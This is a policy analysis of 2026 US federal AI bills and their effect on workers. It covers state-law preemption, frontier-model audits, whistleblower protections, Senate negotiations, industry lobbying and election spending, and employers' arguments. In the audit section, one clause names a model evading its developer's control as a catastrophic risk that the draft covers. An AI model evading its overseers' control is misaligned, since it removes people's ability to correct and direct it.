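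The draft the co-chairs rejected was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Two more members from each party joined them in releasing it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft as long expected, so Obernolte and Trahan had probably settled much of it before the April letter arrived.

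#### The state laws it would override

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does before a model is available for use, including choosing the goals of training, training the model, adjusting it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep their general laws and any law on how people use, sell or distribute AI products.

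This is much narrower than the March 2026 framework, which would also limit state rules on the use of AI. The two agree on AI development, since the administration called it "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

The table applies the draft's wording to laws a state might pass. The answers are inferences from the text, and a court could disagree with some of them.

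| State law | Overridden? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employers must tell workers about monitoring software | No | It regulates use |
| A person must review automated dismissals | No | It regulates use |
| Nobody may sell a hiring tool that has failed a bias test | Probably not | It regulates sale |
| Developers must test hiring models for bias before release | Probably | Testing before release is part of development |
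| Nobody may train an AI model on recordings of workers without their consent | Probably | Training is part of development |
| Nobody may use recordings of workers for any new purpose without their consent | No | It applies whether or not AI is involved |

California's new law on automated dismissals and New York's on monitoring would therefore survive. But a call center that adjusts a chatbot using recordings of its employees' calls would count as a developer under the draft, because the definition includes anyone who substantially modifies an existing model. A state could still protect those employees, but only with a law about recordings in general, and legislators who knew this could usually find wording that worked.

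The draft's ban on state laws covers every AI model, but its main federal duties apply only to companies that have trained extremely large ones. For a small company that trains its own software to rank résumés, the draft would in effect be a moratorium on rules about that training. This gap is less serious because states could still regulate the sale and use of the finished product.

A document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, lists the laws the office expected to be affected. They are a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, part of another California law on marking AI-generated content, and safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. None is a workplace law, but some signatories of the April letter would still lose something. Writers and voice actors can use the summaries to look for signs that a company trained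 a model on their work, and Encode AI co-sponsored California's safety law.

#### Audits and whistleblowers

In exchange, the largest developers would face outside audits. A company would be covered if it had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million the year before. Every six months, an auditor licensed by a center in the Commerce Department would check whether the company was following its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. The company would have 30 days to report the findings to the center. It could owe up to $1 million for each day it broke the rules, and state attorneys general could join in enforcing them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies the bill would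 cover.

The auditors would look only for catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm would also have to occur in one of the ways the draft lists, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. An auditor would have no reason to check whether a model ranks Black applicants lower than white ones. The public could not get the audit reports through a freedom of information request, so the reports would be of little use to a union.

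The section on whistleblowers would do more for ordinary workers. It would bar any employer in interstate commerce, not just AI companies, from punishing an employee or contractor for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law related to AI. They could report it to a regulator, a member of Congress or a supervisor. A worker who won a case would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. Employers could not force the case into arbitration.

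If a company fires a warehouse packer for telling the federal safety agency that an AI system is setting a pace that injures people, current safety law does not let her sue over the dismissal herself. The draft would let her go to court if the Labor Department had not decided her case within 180 days. It would not help her if the company fired her for complaining that the software had counted a broken conveyor against her, because an inaccurate score breaks no federal law.

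#### The workforce provisions

Of the draft's 46 sections, 21 deal with workforce matters. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the law firm DLA Piper, lists workforce impacts among the draft's three main concerns.

Most of those sections, though, are about education or data. The draft would provide scholarships, community college centers and training for schoolteachers. It would also add questions about AI to federal surveys, create a hub for research on AI and the workforce, and invite companies to report how they use AI. The April signatories praised bills to improve labor market data, so they had some reason to welcome the data provisions.

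The part headed "Worker Protections and Adjustment Assistance" has seven sections. One concerns disclosures under the federal law requiring large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Judging by their titles, the other six cover employment forecasts, a prize for better forecasting, a list of in-demand occupations, two reports and a study of a possible aid program for workers displaced by AI. None of the titles mentions monitoring, automated decisions or collective bargaining. Employers would presumably have to answer a question about AI in their layoff disclosures, though New York's experience with a similar form suggests that they would say little.

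#### The objections and the sponsors' answer

Tech Times listed labor unions among the groups opposing the draft. AFSCME backed the June coalition letter's demand for stronger federal protections first. That demand makes sense for the safety and training-data laws but is less persuasive for the workplace, where the draft would take away very little.

Unions still had reasons to worry. Congress could renew the ban after three years and extend it from the development of AI to its use. By then, employers would be used to treating AI as a federal matter. The sponsors also offered unions almost nothing in return, since a union that wanted limits on monitoring would get a survey question instead.

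The AI safety groups objected just as strongly. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the April letter. He told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" and turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". His group was already running ads in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". That phrase describes the 2025 moratorium better than this draft, which would leave most state AI laws on employment in force. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which did not sign the April letter, liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

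Obernolte and Trahan mainly responded that the text was a draft and that they wanted comments. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Trahan said it "protects workers" and invited workers to suggest changes. On preemption, Trahan's office argued that rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers belong at the federal level and that state attorneys general would still enforce them. The draft also responded to critics by exempting laws on the use of AI from preemption, but this did not persuade the commission's co-chairs. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers thought the draft unlikely to get out of committee.

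#### What the sponsors kept

On 23 July, the same six members introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it covers one part of the June draft, the rules for developers of the most advanced models. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the sponsors describe audits, incident reports and a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". They do not mention layoffs, training or labor data.

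Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, said "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" had made the new bill better. In June, Trahan had named workers first among the people whose comments the sponsors wanted. But the sponsors chose to move the part with the least in it for workers first. They may still introduce the workforce sections separately, and a bill about catastrophic risk is not an obvious place for those sections.

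Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the April letter, was somewhat more favorable to the smaller bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). A narrow federal deal might split labor from the AI safety groups, and this bill could become an example if the unions see nothing in it for their members.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it there in September, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

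### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text by mid-September, but Reuters described the terms, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. According to a summary of the Reuters report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

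The effect on workers depends on which state laws the proposal would override. California's rule on dismissals would remain in force if the negotiators meant only laws on catastrophic risk. If they meant AI laws in general, workers in California would lose that rule and get nothing in return, because none of the reported terms concerns employers.

The senators disagreed about other issues. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns in early September, but Gold still considered the bill the most likely route to a law that year. Cruz had already canceled one committee session on the bill before the August recess to focus on child safety.

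By the end of the month, the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the parties had no agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill before the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. No such bill had become law by early December. A late deal remained possible, but the senators had only a few weeks to finish a text, get 60 votes and agree with the House.

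Committee jurisdiction may help explain why worker protections kept dropping out of these bills. The commerce committees handle technology, while other committees handle labor law, so a sponsor who adds limits on workplace monitoring to an AI bill may need a second committee's approval. A sponsor who wants to pass a bill quickly has good reason to leave those limits out. The April signatories asked Congress to act quickly and to give workers a central place in the law, but they did not discuss how these goals might conflict.

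### The White House

The administration did not change its approach after April. Days before the June draft, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. The White House Accord of 29 September was voluntary too. Its publicly known commitments concern safety teams and audits inside AI companies, and there is no sign that it covers workplace monitoring, automated decisions or layoffs.

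Even an accord with strong language on workers would not have met the letter's requests. An accord binds at most the companies that sign it, while millions of employers monitor and dismiss workers. The AFL-CIO and the other groups wanted a legal minimum, which only Congress can pass.

### The proposals and the letter's five requests

The table scores the four main federal proposals against the five requests. "No sign" means that the published or reported terms contain nothing relevant.

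| Request | March 2026 framework | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | No: advice to Congress | No: a draft for comment | No: not passed | No: talks stalled |
| Put workers at the center | No: training and research only | Partly: protects whistleblowers, but the rest is mostly education, data and studies | No sign | No sign |
| Rely on members with labor expertise | No sign | No sign, and the House Democratic Commission's co-chairs rejected it | No sign | No sign |
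| Set a federal minimum | No: overrides state laws and adds no workplace rules | Partly: spares state laws on AI use, but sets no workplace standard | No: sets no workplace standard, though state workplace laws probably survive | No: overrides state laws, to an unknown extent |
| Avoid a narrow or rigid framework | No: no new rulemaking body | Partly: the ban on state laws and the audits expire after three years, but the audits cover only catastrophes | No: covers only the most advanced models | Unclear: no published text |

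The Great American AI Act comes closest to meeting the letter's requests, even though some signatories campaigned against it. Its expiry dates reasonably address the warning about rigidity, because Congress would have to revisit the law after three years, but Congress could also let the audits lapse by doing nothing. The third request is a slightly unfair test of the bills, since the signatories addressed it to the commission and no bill could fully meet it.

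All four meet the letter's requests less fully than the worker bills it seems to have praised. The No Robot Bosses Act, for example, would meet the requests on workers and a federal minimum almost completely. But none of the worker bills has the support of a party leader or a committee chair in the majority, while the Senate draft had both.

### The letter's reach among Republicans

The signatories' attack on the president may have lost them Republican support, but there is little evidence either way. No Republican or Democrat is known to have replied to the letter.

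Some Republicans were already working on parts of what the letter asked for. Josh Hawley had a bill on AI layoffs, and Marsha Blackburn had led the vote to remove the 2025 moratorium. On 21 April, a week before the letter, Jay Obernolte introduced the House version of Mike Rounds's bill for a commission, according to his office's *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026). None of them is known to have dropped a bill or changed position because of the letter.

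Hawley often attacks large technology companies and might not have minded the word "oligarchs". The criticism of Trump was probably the larger problem. Even a Republican who opposes preemption would find it hard to cite a letter that accuses a Republican president of "corporate capture", especially in an election year.

The bipartisan letter from Mark Kelly and Brian Fitzpatrick the same month shows what a milder approach could achieve. They also wanted labor groups and frontline workers to help shape new policies, according to FedScoop. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler responded by offering to work with "Republicans and Democrats alike" who put working families ahead of "tech billionaires". Her language was still harsh, but it targeted an industry rather than the president. Fitzpatrick is one of the most moderate Republicans in the House, so his involvement is weak evidence of what the rest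 of his party would support.

The tone may have mattered less than the lack of specific requests to Republicans. The only members of Congress the signatories gave a specific task were on a commission with no Republicans. They could have asked the Republican chairs of the labor committees for a hearing on workplace monitoring, or asked Cruz to exempt state workplace laws from any Senate bill. They could also have named Hawley when they praised labor data bills, which would have taken one sentence and given other Republican offices a reason to keep reading.

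## How AI companies and employers responded

No AI company, technology trade group or employers' association appears to have answered the letter publicly. HR Dive, a publication for human resources staff, covered it the same day without any comment from industry. The closest thing to a reply is *The Path Forward* (2026), a plan for federal law on workplace AI from SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff that has nearly 340,000 members. The plan came out in May and does not mention the letter.

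Employers had little reason to answer, since the letter contained no direct requests to them and they had just made their case to Congress. On 15 April, Steffens of We Build Progress testified at a House hearing alongside Chatrane Birbal of the CHRO Association, which represents the heads of human resources at nearly 400 large corporations. Together, those corporations employ more than 10 million people in the United States.

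### The claim about lobbying money

The signatories say that AI companies, their investors and their lobbyists spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" in 2025 pressing Congress to block state laws. The text on the Economic Policy Institute's site gives no source for this figure. The most likely source is a count by Public Citizen, which signed the letter. Its report *Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025) found that technology companies spent $314 million on federal lobbying in the first three quarters of 2025.

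That total covers the companies' lobbying on every subject, and it includes eBay, Samsung and a video game trade association. Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia account for only about $54.5 million of it. Minkin (2025) of the watchdog group Issue One counted $36 million in lobbying on all subjects by eight of the largest technology companies in the first half of the year, when Congress was considering the ten-year ban on state laws.

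Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a narrower count, reporting that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That figure omits the companies' own lobbyists, which makes it too low, but it includes the whole fee when a filing lists AI among several issues. It also includes spending by opponents of the AI companies, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against them and paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

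Election money is a separate category. Leading the Future is a network built around a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The network and its affiliates said they raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but they still had $70 million at the end of the year, according to NOTUS (2026). One affiliate, the nonprofit Build American AI, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal instead of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Those ads fit the signatories' description best, but the group does not have to name its donors, and a multimillion-dollar campaign is much smaller than one costing hundreds of millions.

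The claim is therefore plausible only as a total for all the industry's lobbying and political fundraising. Nobody can say how much went toward blocking state laws, because lobbyists don't have to report their fees by issue. But the signatories were right about what the industry wanted. The investor Marc Andreessen publicly supported the ten-year ban, and by August 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing another push against state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). The letter would have been much easier to defend, and nearly as damaging, if it had said that the industry spent hundreds of millions on lobbying in a year when blocking state laws was one of its main requests.

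### The 2026 elections

AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by the November 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A larger figure of $250 million also circulated, but most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

The $79 million supported different policies. Leading the Future, whose main donors include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants a single national standard that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, gets much of its money from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. In a mid-year count, Citation Needed put Leading the Future's spending at $24.7 million and Public First's at $20.8 million. The signatories treated the industry as a single bloc, which reasonably described its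 lobbying in 2025 but had become less accurate by the time they wrote.

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. About two-fifths went to the New York House race of Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Public First spent more to support Bores than Leading the Future spent to oppose him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear win for either network.

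After that, both became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network finished with just over $20 million left.

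The money may still have had an effect. Members of Congress may avoid votes that could attract a hostile advertising campaign, and election results wouldn't show this. But the industry's poor results in November should make members less afraid of such a campaign.

Spending on state elections may matter more for workers, because states are writing most of the new workplace rules. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that super PACs funded by Meta were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates, and that Meta and Google had set up a separate $10 million committee for California's legislative races.

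### The employers' case and the signatories' reply

Employers' groups argue that Congress has already banned much of what people fear from AI. Birbal (2026) wrote in *Written Testimony* that "discrimination using AI is discrimination, period". Disparate impact cases do not require proof of intent, so an employer cannot escape liability by blaming the software. On this view, special rules for AI would mostly add paperwork and might hold a program to a higher standard than a prejudiced manager. Kelley and Rogers (2025), one of whom had been chief of staff to the EEOC chair, similarly dismissed federal agencies' statements on AI as confirming the obvious.

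The signatories' side replies that unenforced laws do little for workers. Birbal cited a 2023 EEOC document on disparate impact in hiring software, but Goldman had told Congress two months earlier that the agency was dismissing disparate impact complaints. Doug Parker of the National Employment Law Project, which signed the letter, wanted Congress to "both enforce existing laws and update protections", according to Legis1's *House Panel Pushes Employer-Led Training as AI Reshapes the American Workforce*.

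SHRM also undercuts the employers' argument that existing law is enough. It wants Congress to update workplace laws to cover AI explicitly, because policymakers did not design the current ones for it. Employers' groups disagree on this point, so lawmakers should not treat the argument as the settled view of employers.

A second argument is that rules written now will become outdated. Birbal said that there was no single way to adopt AI and that companies were "learning in real time". According to the CHRO Association's summary, she recommended guidance and opinion letters over "rigid, one-size-fits-all legislation" when the committee's chair asked how the government could help.

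The signatories also worried about rigidity but wanted a federal minimum that states could improve on. Guidance is easy to update but also easy to withdraw, as happened when the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel withdrew the memo on monitoring. Birbal also asked for a "harmonized" federal framework, which would become outdated too if it stopped states from acting. Her argument is strongest against detailed technical rules, but a right to see and correct the data behind a dismissal should still make sense when the software changes.

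Congress could write a general law and let an agency fill in the details, but businesses dislike that too. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, told New York's City Council on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies cannot estimate the cost of complying with standards that do not exist yet. The Chamber wanted the standards finished before they are enforced. That seems fair if the agency has a deadline, so that it cannot postpone the law forever.

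The signatories most needed to answer the argument about small firms, and they didn't. If an annual bias audit cost $20,000, a landscaping company with 75 workers would pay about $267 per worker, while a company with 5,000 would pay $4. The worker bills exempt only employers with fewer than 11 workers, so the landscaping company would have to comply. SHRM suggests letting small employers rely on vendors' documents and federal templates instead of doing their own technical audits. This is a good idea for bias testing, and the signatories could accept it without giving up much.

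SHRM also warns that heavy rules could widen the gap in AI adoption between large and small employers. In its survey, 60 percent of organizations with at least 5,000 workers used AI in human resources, compared with 33 percent of those with fewer than 100. But in the same survey, the main reason organizations gave for not using AI was that they did not know what it could do. SHRM's figures do not show that regulation causes the gap, though it may add to it.

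Finally, employers say that AI can make work safer and fairer. Most of the CHRO Association's members use automated monitoring to track workers' movements or location for safety. Birbal's examples were discouraging delivery drivers from speeding and keeping track of powerful drugs in hospitals. She also said that well-designed systems could reduce human bias in hiring. She added that over 75 percent of disabled and neurodivergent employees reported doing better work with AI assistants, a figure that comes from Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant.

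The signatories' witnesses accepted that some of these benefits exist. But Birbal described vehicle tracking as serving "employee safety and performance purposes", the same mixture that the school bus driver complained about. AI can also make work less safe. Steffens cited nurses who said that untested software underestimated how sick their patients were, leaving the nurses without enough time or staff.

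The two witnesses also meant different things by giving workers a say. Birbal described employers offering training, toolkits and chances to give feedback. Steffens wanted unions, which can bargain over a system and file a complaint the day it goes wrong. Birbal's version depends on the employer's goodwill, because an employer can ignore feedback with few consequences.

### The deal in SHRM's framework

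SHRM partly agrees with the letter. It would require transparency and human oversight when AI is likely to affect hiring, promotion, dismissal or pay. In its example of a promotion decision, workers can also challenge the result. This would give most workers more protection than they have now.

In return, employers that followed voluntary standards in good faith would get a "safe harbor" protecting them from some federal claims, including certain discrimination claims. SHRM repeatedly says in its examples that workers would keep their protection against intentional discrimination, but it does not say the same about disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages one group even if nobody intended it. Suppose a restaurant chain's hiring software unintentionally rejects far more Black applicants than white ones. If the chain had kept its vendor's test documents and had managers review the rankings,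 the applicants might lose a claim they could bring today.

SHRM also opposes individual disclosures for each decision made with AI. Without them, the warehouse packer might know that the company used software to assess her but never learn that it had counted the broken conveyor against her, and a right to challenge the decision would be of little use to her without that data.

The AFL-CIO and its allies would presumably reject this deal, especially if it came with preemption. But it would be a useful place to start negotiating, because both sides accept notice and human review for the most important decisions. In its June statement on the Great American AI Act, SHRM again supported "appropriate oversight for higher-risk uses of AI".

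### What AI companies propose for workers

AI companies' proposals are mostly about people who need new skills or lose their jobs. In September 2025, OpenAI promised to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. A month later, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas in *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, including training grants, aid for displaced workers modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, and a tax on AI use much like the "token tax" that the Economic Policy Institute's economists later suggested. Anthropic offered these as ideas for researchers and governments to study, so they commit the company to very little.

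In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these measures deals with workplace monitoring, automated decisions or pay. Slower development might give workers more time to adjust, but employers could still use the tools they already had in any way the law allowed.

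### Duties on developers and duties on employers

Most of the rules AI companies support apply to developers, who train and release models, while the worker bills mainly regulate employers, who use software to make decisions about people. Some problems need both kinds of rules, but many of the letter's concerns depend on what employers do.

| Problem | What a developer could do | What the employer would have to do |
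|---|---|---|
| A hiring model ranks Black men lower | Test and correct the model before selling it | Check the results for its own applicants |
| A scanner counts a broken conveyor as idle time | Let workers record the reason for a gap | Correct the data before punishing anyone |
| Nobody tells workers about monitoring | Supply a standard notice | Give workers the notice |
| The target is too fast to be safe | Very little | Lower the target |
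| A model could help someone make a biological weapon | Test the model and restrict what it will do | Very little |

An AI company can sincerely support strict safety laws while taking no position on workplace monitoring. A large developer that already tests its models would comply with a legal duty to test them at fairly low cost, and the duty would also bind its competitors. Limits on employers offer it no such advantage and could reduce its sales, because employers are its customers.

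Workers may not be able to rely on Anthropic's side of the election fight. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that in February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, which Anthropic said opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". That position protects state workplace laws for now. But if Congress passed strong rules on catastrophic risk, Anthropic could call them adequate even if the same bill overrode California's law on automated dismissals.

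Employers that buy hiring software, by contrast, would rather have the vendor test it, and SHRM's plan for small firms relies on vendors' documents. But the vendor may be too small to be covered by the laws on frontier developers, and it may not make the final hiring decision. Unless Congress gives such vendors duties of their own, an employer could reject an applicant after relying on the vendor's tests of the software, even though no law required the vendor to do them properly.
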